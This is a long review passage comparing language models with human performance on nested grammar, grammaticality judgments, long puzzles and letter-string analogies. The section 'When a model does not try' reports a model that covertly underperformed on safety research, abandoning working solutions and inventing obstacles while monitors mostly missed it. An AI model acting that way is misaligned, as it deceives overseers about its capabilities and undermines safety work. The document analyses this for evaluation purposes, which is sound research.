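The first of two disputes about grammar concerns sentences nested inside other sentences. In "The keys that the man holds are red", the verb "are" belongs to "keys" and "holds" belongs to "man". *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether four versions of GPT-2 gave the right form of each verb a higher probability than the wrong one. On short sentences like the example above, the models made almost no errors on the inner verb.

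The researchers then added three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". When the inner subject was singular and the nouns on either side were plural, all four models chose the right form of the inner verb less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. The plural nouns most likely pulled them towards the wrong form. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models fall short in recursive processing, the ability to apply a rule to its own output, which many linguists consider central to human language.

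The human scores came from an earlier study by Lakretz and others, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). People also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they stayed above chance. That study examined an older type of network and attributed its errors to the small number of units that tracked whether a distant subject was singular or plural. Once those units were occupied by the outer subject, the network could not store the number of a second distant subject. Short inner clauses caused less trouble because other units handled them.

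Andrew Lampinen noticed in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024) that the people had received instructions, training examples and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. He therefore gave Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, several example sentences before each test sentence. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, reports that Chinchilla then did better than the people, even in the hardest conditions. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they saw the difficult structures, even after their training.

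Matched conditions give humans and models equivalent instructions, examples, practice and means of answering. Here, matching the practice removed the gap. The languages also differed, with people reading Italian sentences and GPT-2 reading English ones, but Lampinen's result makes this difference less important.

Chinchilla is far larger than GPT-2, but size alone is unlikely to explain its success. Millière notes that GPT-3, which has more parameters than Chinchilla but trained on less text, also failed to beat chance in the same condition without examples.

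It is harder to tell whether the examples revealed an ability or taught one. A few examples could teach a model to match the verb to the second noun, which would give the right answer without understanding nesting. But Chinchilla also handled sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen, where a rule about the second noun would not be enough. And if practice taught the model something new, the same may be true of the people. Either way, the original comparison is not evidence that people have a component the models lack.

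### Asking about grammar or measuring it

The second dispute began when Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT whether English sentences were grammatically correct. They used 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked about each one ten times. The models were right 57 per cent of the time, and none beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. The models also often changed their answers when the question was repeated. Eighty people who judged the same sentences were more accurate on the ungrammatical ones and more consistent.

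The models answered yes far too often. Davinci-003, the later GPT-3 version, answered yes 89.1 per cent of the time and was right in 55.6 per cent of cases. Half the sentences were grammatical, so it must have accepted about 95 per cent of those and 84 per cent of the ungrammatical ones.

A bias towards yes is an auxiliary factor, and we can estimate how much it lowered davinci-003's accuracy. Suppose the model computes an internal score for each sentence's correctness and answers yes whenever the score passes a cut-off. If the scores follow the usual bell curves, the best cut-off would raise accuracy from 56 to about 63 per cent, so the bias explains only a small part of the failure.

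Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, suspected that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct also tests whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant grammatical feature, and checked which one the model gave the higher probability. The models scored at or near 100 per cent on everything except centre embedding, the kind of nesting that Lakretz and colleagues studied. People had also done badly on those sentences, getting 47.1 per cent right.

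Hu and colleagues also repeated the original test with the humans' exact instructions, which told them to press C for correct and N for not correct. Davinci-003 no longer showed a bias towards yes, but its accuracy stayed near chance, roughly in line with the estimate above. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the humans.

| Measure | Davinci-002 | Davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Open question about each sentence | 59% | 56% |
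| The humans' instructions | near chance | near chance |
| More probable sentence of a pair | near 100%, except centre embedding | near 100%, except centre embedding |
| Best single cut-off on probability | 60% | 58% |

The last row comes from Leivada, Günther and Dentella's *Reply to Hu et al* (2024). They object that Hu and colleagues replaced judgements about single sentences with comparisons between two, although people can judge a sentence on its own. They argue that if probability reflects knowledge of grammar, a probability cut-off should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but even the best cut-off was right only 58 to 60 per cent of the time. They add that fewer than half of the sentences in the new test came from the original, and that nobody had tested people on the pairs.

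*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains why a probability cut-off should work badly even for a model that has learned the grammar. A sentence's probability depends on both how likely anyone is to express its message and whether it is well formed. Suppose one message has a probability of one in a million, another has a probability of one in a trillion, and a grammatical error makes either sentence a thousand times less probable. For each message, the correct version is much more probable than the faulty one. But the faulty version of the common message, at one in a billion, is a thousand times more probable than the correct version of the rare one. The same effect appears in GPT-2, which gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge".

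This answers the argument from the cut-off, but it does not show that the models can judge single sentences. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, provide better evidence. They trained a simple classifier on the numbers inside several models, using ordinary sentences and scrambled copies of them. On single sentences, the classifier distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical ones better than probability did. It was worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, so it was not just detecting odd meanings. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, found a similar separation across 25 models. These results show that the information is present in the models, but they do not show that it guides the models' answers, because a classifier can pick up information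 that a model never uses.

Leivada and colleagues make a stronger case about the comparison with people. Hu and colleagues found that people accepted a sentence more often when davinci-002 assigned it a higher probability relative to its partner, with a correlation of 0.74. Some of that agreement arises because people and models both favour the grammatical sentences, so it is weaker evidence of finer similarities. Leivada and colleagues also dispute how Hu and colleagues marked some answers. When a model replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", Hu and colleagues counted it as a correct C. One example does not show how much such marking raised the scores, but it is a reason for caution about the claim that GPT-4 beat people.

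The original failure is thus poor evidence that the models lacked knowledge of grammar, but good evidence that the two GPT-3 versions could not report such knowledge when asked, as most people can. Whether this counts against them depends on whether the test is meant to measure knowledge of grammar or the ability to report it.

The critics also removed the disputed demand, as Bitterman would have advised. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) asked simple questions about meaning instead of grammar. For example, if John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, did Mary deceive Lucy? Seven models performed at chance as a group, while 400 people were mostly right. A gap that remains after the suspected factor is removed is much better evidence of a missing capacity than the original gap. But the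 models varied widely, and ChatGPT-4 got 83 per cent. The models, unlike people, also did better when they had to answer in one word, so the answer format was still lowering their scores.

### Very long puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues tested models that write out their reasoning on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. The models solved small puzzles and failed completely on large ones. The researchers then included a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, but the models still failed at about the same size. This control shows that the failures were not due only to difficulty in finding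 the procedure.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the models had run out of room to write their answers under a 64,000-token limit. If a move takes about ten tokens, a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 discs would need about 330,000, so no model could have succeeded. But ten discs would need only about 10,000, and models were already failing at that size. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution.

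In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether models had failed because some puzzles were unsolvable or because the length of their answers was limited. Unsolvable puzzles explained the river-crossing failures, since models given only solvable versions succeeded with more than 100 pairs of travellers. The length limit mostly did not explain the Tower of Hanoi failures. Models still ran into trouble at around eight discs when they could solve the puzzle in smaller stages, which eased the limit.

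The remaining failures do not show that a component is missing. A solution counts as correct only if every move is right, so a model that gets each move right with probability 0.999 would solve 97 per cent of puzzles with five discs, 77 per cent with eight, 36 per cent with ten and 2 per cent with twelve. This looks like a sudden collapse, but the error rate per move is the same throughout. Shojaee and colleagues did not test people, and many people who understand the puzzle would make a slip somewhere in writing out the 1,023 moves that ten discs require. Showing a difference of kind would require measuring errors per move in both people and models, and finding that the models' errors are not just more frequent slips.

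### When a model does not try

Animal researchers have to worry about motivation, because an animal that is not hungry may ignore a puzzle it could solve. The same worry now seems relevant to language models. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the stated purpose was research on making AI more capable, and about 10 per cent when it was safety research.

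Someone who saw only the second figure would underestimate the model's skill by more than a third. The matched tasks are not identical, but an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap between the two sets, which makes it less likely that the safety tasks were simply harder. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. "Motivation" here therefore refers to an effect of the framing and does not imply that the model has desires like an animal's.

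Such effects are a serious problem for any test that finds a capacity missing, because the model's output did not state that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Varying the stated purpose of a task can expose the problem, but only if the model performs as well as it can under at least one of those purposes. The 16 per cent figure may be too low.

### Which people?

A gap also depends on the human score, which researchers often assume instead of measuring. Buckner argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* that anthropofabulation also distorts comparisons with neural networks. With this bias, people overestimate how rational and independent of outside help their own thinking is, and they define a capacity by the particular way humans show it.

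Buckner's examples from animal research show how the bias affects experiments. Researchers have tested human infants on a familiar caregiver's lap, while chimpanzees were separated from strangers by a plastic screen. Anyone who assumes that human performance does not depend on such support will see no problem with the comparison.

The same bias affects how we count experience. When critics say that a child learns from one example while neural networks need millions, they often count the child's whole encounter with an object as a single example. Buckner argues that an infant who plays with a toy for ten minutes sees it from thousands of angles, and that the brain replays such experiences during sleep, so tens of thousands of examples may be a fairer count. The exact number is speculative, because nobody knows how much the brain learns from each view. Similarly, adults who can copy an unfamiliar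 written character after seeing it once have had years of practice with other characters.

People also make errors on tasks that researchers assume are trivial. *Language models and psychological sciences* cites a finding that about a fifth of people consider 400 "more even" than 798. If a model gave this answer, it might easily be treated as an example of machines failing to understand numbers.

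Even when human performance is measured, the choice of which people to count affects the comparison. Dentella and colleagues removed 14 people from their grammar study for failing attention checks and tested 80 others. This is sensible if the aim is to learn what attentive people know, but it removes inattention, an auxiliary factor, from the human scores, and the models' scores had no similar correction. In their later study of comprehension, Dentella and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4 with the best performers, the 51 people out of 400 who made no errors. That comparison can show that the model has not reached the human ceiling, but it cannot show that the model lacks something people in general have.

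A fair human baseline comes from people who took the same test as the model, with the same examples, instructions and ways of answering. It includes the variation in their scores as well as the average, and uses the same exclusion rules for people and models. The right comparison also depends on the purpose. An engineer may reasonably want an assistant to make no errors, but falling short of that standard isn't evidence that the assistant differs from people.

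### Can any failure be excused?

Naming a possible obstacle is not enough to explain away a model's failure. If it were, no failure could show that a model lacks a capacity, because a defender could blame the prompt, then the answer format, then the shortage of examples, then the model's motivation. Macphail's critics raised the same complaint about animals.

We should blame a failure on an obstacle, rather than a missing capacity, only if removing the obstacle restores performance. Giving Chinchilla examples closed the gap on nested grammar, and replacing unsolvable river-crossing puzzles with solvable ones turned failure into success. But removing the bias towards answering yes barely improved davinci-003's performance. The claim that models fail analogy problems because of difficulty with counting should be tested the same way.

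The change must also leave the tested task to the model. A calculator would restore performance on long multiplication, but only by doing the multiplication itself. One check is to give the same help to a system that certainly lacks the capacity, such as a program that only counts how often words occur together. If that system also passes, the help contained the answer. Another check is to test whether the model succeeds on harder items that the help did not cover, as Chinchilla did with deeper nesting.

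If a model still fails after a researcher removes a possible obstacle, the case for a missing capacity gets stronger. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a model lacks a capacity and that exactly one of five obstacles is hiding it. Four of the obstacles are known, the fifth is something nobody has thought of, and all five are equally likely. If the researcher removes the four known obstacles and the model still fails, the probability that it lacks the capacity rises from 50 to about 83 per cent. The probability stays below 100 per cent because the fifth obstacle could still be hiding the capacity, just as an unknown obstacle remained possible for Bitterman's fish.

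This calculation assumes that only one obstacle is at work. If a model both misunderstands the question and has too little room to reason, fixing either problem alone may change nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time could wrongly dismiss both. Researchers therefore have to remove all the known obstacles together at least once before a failure is good evidence of what the model lacks.

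## Do language models reason by analogy as people do?

In 2008, the psychologist Keith Holyoak and two other researchers argued that humans are the only animals that reason about higher-order relations. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) argued that a language model can reason by analogy. They reported that GPT-3 solved several kinds of analogy problem without any training on them, often better than university students. When critics changed the problems, GPT-3 did badly. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the changes had made the problems hard for a reason unrelated to analogy.

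### What GPT-3 solved

Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies as a simple way to study how people make analogies. A typical problem asks what i j k l should change to if a b c d changes to a b c e. Most people answer i j k m. They notice that the last letter has moved one place along the alphabet, and they make the same change to the new string. The answer i j k e also fits the example, by the rule "replace the last letter with e". Webb and colleagues counted only i j k m, the more abstract answer, as correct.

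In harder problems, the solver has to adapt the rule. In i i j j k k l l, each pair of letters has to count as one unit. In "cold, cool, warm", the next item is "hot". Webb and colleagues gave problems like these to GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students'. On a problem that half the students solved, GPT-3 would have about a 64 per cent chance of being right.

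They also wrote matrix puzzles in digits, modelled on Raven's matrices:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 9 3 | 8 9 2 | 1 9 7 |
| 8 4 7 | 1 4 3 | 5 4 2 |
| 1 2 2 | 5 2 7 | ? |

One puzzle given to GPT-3 and 40 students asks for the missing cell in a grid where each cell holds three digits. In each row, the first digits are 5, 8 and 1 in some order, the middle digit stays the same, and the last digits are 3, 2 and 7 in some order. The row with the missing cell still needs a first digit of 8 and a last digit of 3, and its middle digit is 2, so the answer is 8 2 3. GPT-3's odds of writing the right answer were 1.88 times those of the students, although the best student solved every puzzle. The puzzles were new, so GPT-3 could not have memorised them.

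In 2008, Holyoak and his co-authors predicted that no animal would solve puzzles that require considering two relations together. The digit puzzles are a weak test of that ability. The example has three rules, but each applies to a different digit, so a solver can handle the rules one at a time.

The story problems come closer to the 2008 claim, because they depend on relations between relations. In one source story, a mule sees some pears, suspects they are rotten and wants to find out, but can't reach them. In one of the two comparison stories, a girl suspects some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but can't afford them. In the other, she wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides they are probably boring. The two stories about the girl contain similar events, but only the first has the same causes as the mule story.

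Here 54 students clearly beat GPT-3, whose odds of choosing the right story were about 0.37 times theirs. When the stories had different characters and settings, as in this example, GPT-3 was not reliably better than chance. GPT-3 was therefore weakest on the task closest to what Holyoak had considered unique to humans. GPT-4 did better on this task in a preliminary test.

Webb and colleagues suggested that people split a hard puzzle into parts because their computing capacity is limited, while a large model might solve the whole puzzle at once. They did not claim that GPT-3 works the way people do.

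### The same problems in a shuffled alphabet

The ordinary alphabet appears often in internet text, and some web pages discuss letter-string problems. Hodel and West (2023) therefore argued in *Response* that GPT-3 might be relying on familiar material. They used altered items of a kind described in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which move a familiar task into an unfamiliar setting. One example is arithmetic in base 9, where 5 + 5 is written 11.

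Hodel and West put the alphabet in this order, and showed it with every problem:

| Positions | Letters |
|---|---|
| 1 to 13 | x y l k w b f z t n j r q |
| 14 to 26 | a h v g m u o p d i c s e |

Suppose b f z t changes to b f z n. What should p d i c change to? The first three letters stay the same, and t becomes n. In the alphabet printed with the problem, n comes straight after t, so the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one. In that alphabet, s comes after c, so the answer is p d i s. Different wrong answers would suggest different mistakes.

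| Answer | Rule that would produce it |
|---|---|
| p d i s | Replace the last letter with the next one in the printed alphabet |
| p d i d | Replace it with the next one in the ordinary alphabet |
| p d i n | Replace it with n |
| p d i c s | Add the next letter without removing any |

Hodel and West also made some steps two letters long. With both changes, GPT-3 got less than 10 per cent right on four of the six problem types, while 121 students still did well. GPT-3 did better at sorting letters and at deleting a repeated one, where the answer contains only letters already in the problem.

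Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, varied the alphabet more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and also made up alphabets of symbols. People recruited online got 75 per cent right across all of these and the ordinary alphabet, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-3, 45 per cent for GPT-4 and 35 per cent for GPT-3.5. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse with rearranged letters and worse still with symbols.

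Lewis and Mitchell tested whether the models understood the invented alphabets by asking which letter came before or after a given one, and GPT-4 was almost always right. They also tried a prompt based on the instructions for people, including a worked example, but the models did better with a plainer prompt. Missing practice therefore doesn't explain this gap, although it did explain the gap in nested grammar.

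The models also did worse than people with the ordinary alphabet, contrary to the original result, mainly because Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better than the UCLA students. Whether GPT-3 outperformed people therefore depended partly on which people took the test. The students had taken part for course credit, while Lewis and Mitchell paid people with good records on earlier tasks and warned them that they would not be paid if they failed an attention check.

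Hodel and West doubt that any such comparison can settle the matter. They point out that adults would outscore children on these problems, yet children can reason by analogy. This is a good objection to comparing overall scores, but a weaker one to comparing how much each group's score changes when the alphabet does, because a child who understands "next letter" should cope with a reordered alphabet, at least on easy items.

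The gradual fall in the models' scores as more letters moved does not by itself show a difference of degree. A model that knew only the ordinary alphabet could solve every problem with no moved letters and fail all the others, and its average score would also fall gradually. If each problem uses ten different letters, about 37 per cent of problems contain no moved letter when two of the 26 have moved, 7 per cent when five have moved, and almost none when ten have.

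### Did the shuffled alphabet test counting?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the shuffled alphabet had added the need to convert letters into positions in the new alphabet. This requires precise counting, which language models do badly.

Webb and colleagues had made a similar defence in their original study. They gave GPT-3 a story about a genie who moves jewels between bottles, then asked it to work out how to move gumballs between bowls. When asked, it matched the parts of the two situations correctly, but its plans made no mechanical sense. They blamed poor physical reasoning but did not test that explanation. This time, they tested their explanation by giving GPT-4 the ability to write and run code.

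In one problem, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a short program that looked up the letters' positions. It found that the last letter had moved two places, from v to m, and then ran code to find the letter two places after f. This gave the correct answer, k w b t.

In the final version of their reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) report that GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could run code. Without code, it got 21.7 per cent right. When they told the version that could run code not to do so, it got 22.5 per cent right, so the improvement came from running code. Writing out its reasoning without code helped, but GPT-4 still scored well below both people and the version with code. GPT-4 got only 10.8 per cent right when asked how far apart two letters were in the new alphabet.

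GPT-4's training data could have included Hodel and West's problems, so Webb and colleagues repeated the code-assisted test using an alphabet of their own. The scores were nearly identical. They also found that GPT-4 missed nine of the ten problems where a sequence continued by skipping a letter. In those nine, it had assumed a gap of one instead of using code to measure the gap in the example. It had measured the gap in the tenth and answered correctly.

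Lewis and Mitchell (2024) rejected the counting explanation in a second paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote that a solver only has to understand what "next" and "previous" mean in the given alphabet, and doesn't have to work out that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first. They added that Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately kept arithmetic out of letter-string problems.

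The two sides therefore need different accounts of how people solve the problems. If Webb and colleagues are right, people also have to keep track of positions, but find it so easy that it hardly affects their scores. Millière and Rathkopf take this view, saying that people may not number the letters but must still track how many steps to take, which is trivial when they can see the alphabet. If Lewis and Mitchell are right, people see that two letters are neighbours and don't need to count.

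Lewis and Mitchell's account is more convincing for the problem with p d i c, because s is printed right beside c. Counting matters more when the step is two letters, but the models also did badly on Lewis and Mitchell's problems, where the step was one. However, if the problem requires only an understanding of "next", their account leaves it unclear why GPT-4 fails, since GPT-4 can nearly always name the next letter.

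One possible explanation is that the analogy also requires the reverse operation. The solver has to recognise how t and n are related before applying that relation to c. GPT-4 could name the letter after t, but its score of 10.8 per cent suggests that it could rarely say how two given letters were related. If so, the obstacle is recognising a relation in an unfamiliar order, and "counting" is a misleading name for it.

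Whether this difficulty is an auxiliary factor depends on what counts as reasoning by analogy. Webb and colleagues treat locating letters as a task that supplies the inputs to analogical reasoning, so GPT-4 could fail at it and still be able to reason by analogy. Lewis and Mitchell wanted to test whether a solver can understand relations in new material. By that standard, GPT-4 without code failed at part of analogical reasoning itself.

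### Did code reveal an ability or supply one?

GPT-4 still did much of the tested task itself when it used code. The interpreter looked up letters and did the arithmetic, but GPT-4 identified the letters' positions as relevant, found the rule and wrote the program. The researchers had given it no hint to use code.

But the program also changed the problem by converting letters to positions. It turned b f z t → b f z n into 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10, and p d i c into 21 22 23 24. The critics had shuffled the alphabet to remove a familiar sequence, and the conversion replaced it with another. A model that could find rules only in familiar sequences would also pass if it knew how to make the conversion.

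Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that this is much of the purpose of analogy. GPT-4 made the conversion without being prompted to, so the complete system solved problems unlike those in its training data. This is a good reply to the claim that GPT-4 can only repeat what it has read, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 could recognise the relation directly in the shuffled alphabet, as people did without code. Webb and colleagues accept that people don't solve these problems by running code.

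They also point to GPT-4's mistakes. Suppose x k l y w changes to x y l k w, and the solver has to change h r q a j in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters by the new alphabet, which gives j r q a h. Swapping the second and fourth letters fits the example just as well, and gives h a q r j. Lewis and Mitchell found that 39 per cent of people's errors followed a valid alternative rule like this, compared with 22 per cent of GPT-4's and 6 per cent of GPT-3's. When GPT-4 could use code, its figure was 38 per cent.

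That match is weak evidence of a shared process. If code eliminates the errors that come from misplacing letters, other kinds of error will make up a larger share of those that remain, even if they are no more frequent than before. The valid alternatives also came mostly from one type of problem, replacing a letter that was out of place. In the 2024 version of the reply, they account for 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors, and 16 of those 23 came from problems of this type. GPT-4 with code got all 20 such problems wrong.

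### Failures without an alphabet

If models struggled only with letter positions, they should cope with altered problems that have no alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell tested this with the digit matrices. In one version, they moved the empty cell from the bottom right to a random position. In another, they replaced the digits with symbols and left out the puzzles that depend on numerical order.

| | Original puzzles | Empty cell moved | Symbols for digits |
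|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

Moving the empty cell sharply lowered both models' scores but did not lower people's. The starting scores were fairly close and well below 100 per cent, so the comparison is fair. Counting letters cannot explain the result, and GPT-4 correctly identified the empty cell in all nine positions.

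Too little computation might explain why the models did worse when the empty cell wasn't last. An answer in the last cell simply continues the text, but an answer in an earlier cell also depends on what follows it, and the prompt told the models to give only the answer. Lewis and Mitchell left written-out reasoning, and models trained for it, to future work. The models' scores barely changed when symbols replaced the digits, which counts in their favour because a model that relied on familiar strings of digits should have done much worse.

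The order of the answer options in the story problems also affected GPT-4 but not people. GPT-4 chose correctly in all 18 problems when the right story came first, but in only 13 when it came second, while people were right 78 per cent of the time in both orders. Averaged over the two orders, GPT-4 still scored higher than people, at 86 per cent. A preference for the first option can hide a capacity, and averaging reduces this effect. Rewording the correct stories lowered GPT-4's score from 86 to 72 per cent and people's from 78 to 70, but 18 problems are too few to show whether the model's drop was really larger.

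### Newer models

The exchange between the two groups covered no model newer than GPT-4, but *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still relies on Lewis and Mitchell's scores when it discusses letter strings. Some newer models have had similar trouble. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1 70B, an open model, became less accurate as more letters moved, even with a worked example in each prompt.

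Other results are more favourable to language models. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which solvers had to use the meanings of words to complete strings of symbols. Claude 3 reached the human level, while two other models fell short. The review cautions that the result comes from a single experimental design.

Models that write out long chains of reasoning also do well on several analogy tests. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), such models answered 83 to 91 per cent of the analogical questions correctly, compared with 73 to 78 per cent of the deductive ones. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025) tested two of them, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, on text versions of Raven-style puzzles. o3-mini did better on the standard set and R1 on an extended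 one. The two models wrote about a hundred times as much text as ordinary language models. If people solve the same puzzles with far less working, the remaining difference could be one of degree.

By late 2026, scores varied widely even among strong models. In *ARCANA* (2026), a test of abstraction and analogy, Gemini 3 Pro gave correct analogies in 183 of 200 cases, GPT-5.2 in 159 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 75. Problem format also mattered a great deal. In a category about electric clocks, Gemini solved none of the problems when given only text and all of them when also given pictures. Someone who tested it only with text might have concluded that it could not make those analogies.

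None of these tests gave a reasoning model a shuffled alphabet, so they don't show whether such a model would pass without running code. Indirect evidence suggests that the best ones might. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly, without running code, on puzzle games with unknown rules, where it had to discover relations in unfamiliar material. GPT-4's failures are therefore poor evidence of what the leading models of 2026 lack.

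### Which observations would separate kind from degree?

The two groups made some of the observations that could separate a difference of kind from one of degree, and left others unmade.

| Observation | What it would favour | Did either group find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling lowers people's and models' scores by similar amounts | The same process, perhaps in different amounts | No, the models fell much further |
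| Written reasoning alone closes the gap | Too little computation, or a difference of degree | In part, since GPT-4 improved but stayed below people |
| Code closes the gap | An obstacle in locating or relating letters | Yes, for GPT-4 |
| Models fail altered problems that have no alphabet | Some weakness besides counting | Yes, when the empty cell moved |
| Models still fail with all known obstacles removed together, whatever their size and room for reasoning | A difference of kind | Neither group tested this |

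The large drop on shuffled alphabets is good evidence that GPT-3 and GPT-4 relied more on familiar letter order than people did when solving the ordinary letter strings. It does not show that the models lacked a component of the human process, because a weaker version of that process could also fail when the order is unfamiliar. The partial improvement from written reasoning fits that possibility. In the tests with code, GPT-4 could find and apply many of the rules once it had the positions, so it is also implausible that it was completely unable to reason by analogy.

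To help locate the weakness without turning the letters into familiar numbers, a researcher could tell both people and models that n comes straight after t, and let them decide what should happen to p d i c. A model that then succeeds without code probably had trouble recognising the relation between t and n. If it still fails, although it can name the letter after c when asked, its difficulty is in applying a relation from one string to the other. That would be much stronger evidence against a capacity for analogy than failure on the original problem.

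## Which patterns of errors can tell one mechanism from another?

GPT-4 with code solved about as many shuffled-alphabet problems as people did, but people solved them without writing a program. Scores alone can't distinguish these methods, because many processes can produce the same behaviour. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, call this the many-to-one mapping problem. They recommend focusing less on whether a subject solves a problem and more on its characteristic errors, biases and limits. Taylor (2015), in *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence*, complained that a century of comparing species by their successes had produced much debate but little progress.

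Error patterns can help identify the mechanism that produced them, as with the baboons' failure on samples of two different pictures. Researchers can look for such patterns by tracking how performance changes as a task gets harder, comparing which items two systems miss, or fitting rival models of the decision process to every choice a subject makes.

### Sripada's argument from shared effects

In August 2026, the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada argued on the podcast Mindscape that language models are "cognitive cousins" of people rather than alien intelligences that happen to sound human. He relies on effects that psychologists described long before language models existed. People struggle with nested sentences such as "A man that a woman that a child knows loves ran". They remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. They also take longer to find a green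 L among red Ls and green Ts as the display gets more crowded. Sripada says that models show all these effects too. He argues that because psychologists know some of the mechanisms behind them in people, models probably have similar mechanisms.

Sripada adds that counting similarities in behaviour won't settle the question, and admits to presenting mainly one side. How strongly a shared effect is evidence for a shared mechanism depends on how many other mechanisms would also produce it, and this differs among the three examples.

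Sripada names no particular study of nested sentences. In the grammar experiments described earlier, such sentences were hard for both people and models, but Chinchilla did better than the people after it was given a few examples. Psychologists usually attribute the human difficulty to limited memory. The models may have made the same errors for other reasons, either because such sentences were rare in their training text or because the test's requirements were unclear to them.

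The evidence from list memory is more detailed. After recalling one word, a person tends to recall a neighbouring word next, more often the one that followed it in the list than the one before it. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) explains how a standard model of human memory produces both tendencies. The model stores each word with a mental context that changes slowly. Recalling a word brings back its context, which resembles the contexts of its neighbours on both sides. The word also became part of the context for later words but not earlier ones, so recall moves forward more often than backward.

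Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, contain components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what came next. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that removing these heads makes models much less likely to continue a repeated sequence in order. Induction heads therefore give a model a forward tendency by looking up a position in text that is still available. People share this tendency but have to reconstruct the past. These might be two descriptions of one process, but the shared tendency doesn't establish that.

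The advantage for items at the beginning and end of a list is even weaker evidence. *Beyond Semantics* cites work that found it in transformers and also in state-space models, which keep a running summary instead of looking back at each earlier token. If such different designs both show this advantage, it does little to identify the mechanism.

Other features of list memory differ between people and models. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 models with downloadable parameters and compared the results with published human results. On the first attempt at a list of 16 words, people recalled 7.2 and the models 13.5. People then improved by about one and a half words with each repetition, while the models got slightly worse. The list stayed visible to the models, so the comparison doesn't measure how well they remember.

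### Searching a crowded picture

A green L among red Ls seems to pop out, however many red Ls surround it. Finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts requires combining colour and shape, which psychologists call conjunction search. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) found that models that accept images made no errors when the target popped out. In conjunction search they got about 90 per cent right with five objects and much less as the number grew. Princeton University's *Using Tools of Cognitive Science to Decipher Modern Artificial Intelligence* attributes this to the binding problem, the difficulty of keeping one object's features together when other objects share some of them.

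In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) gave the same pictures to 1,250 people and three lightweight Google models. Each picture contained 4 to 256 shapes, and the task was to say whether one of them was a solid yellow square (or a solid yellow cube in the three-dimensional version). Across 18 kinds of search, the rank correlation between human and model error rates was 0.82, so the searches that people found hard were mostly hard for the models too.

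The correlation is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks. A yellow square stands out less among yellow circles and blue squares than among blue circles alone, so almost any system working from imperfect information would have more trouble finding it there. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility, which would explain the correlation without a shared process.

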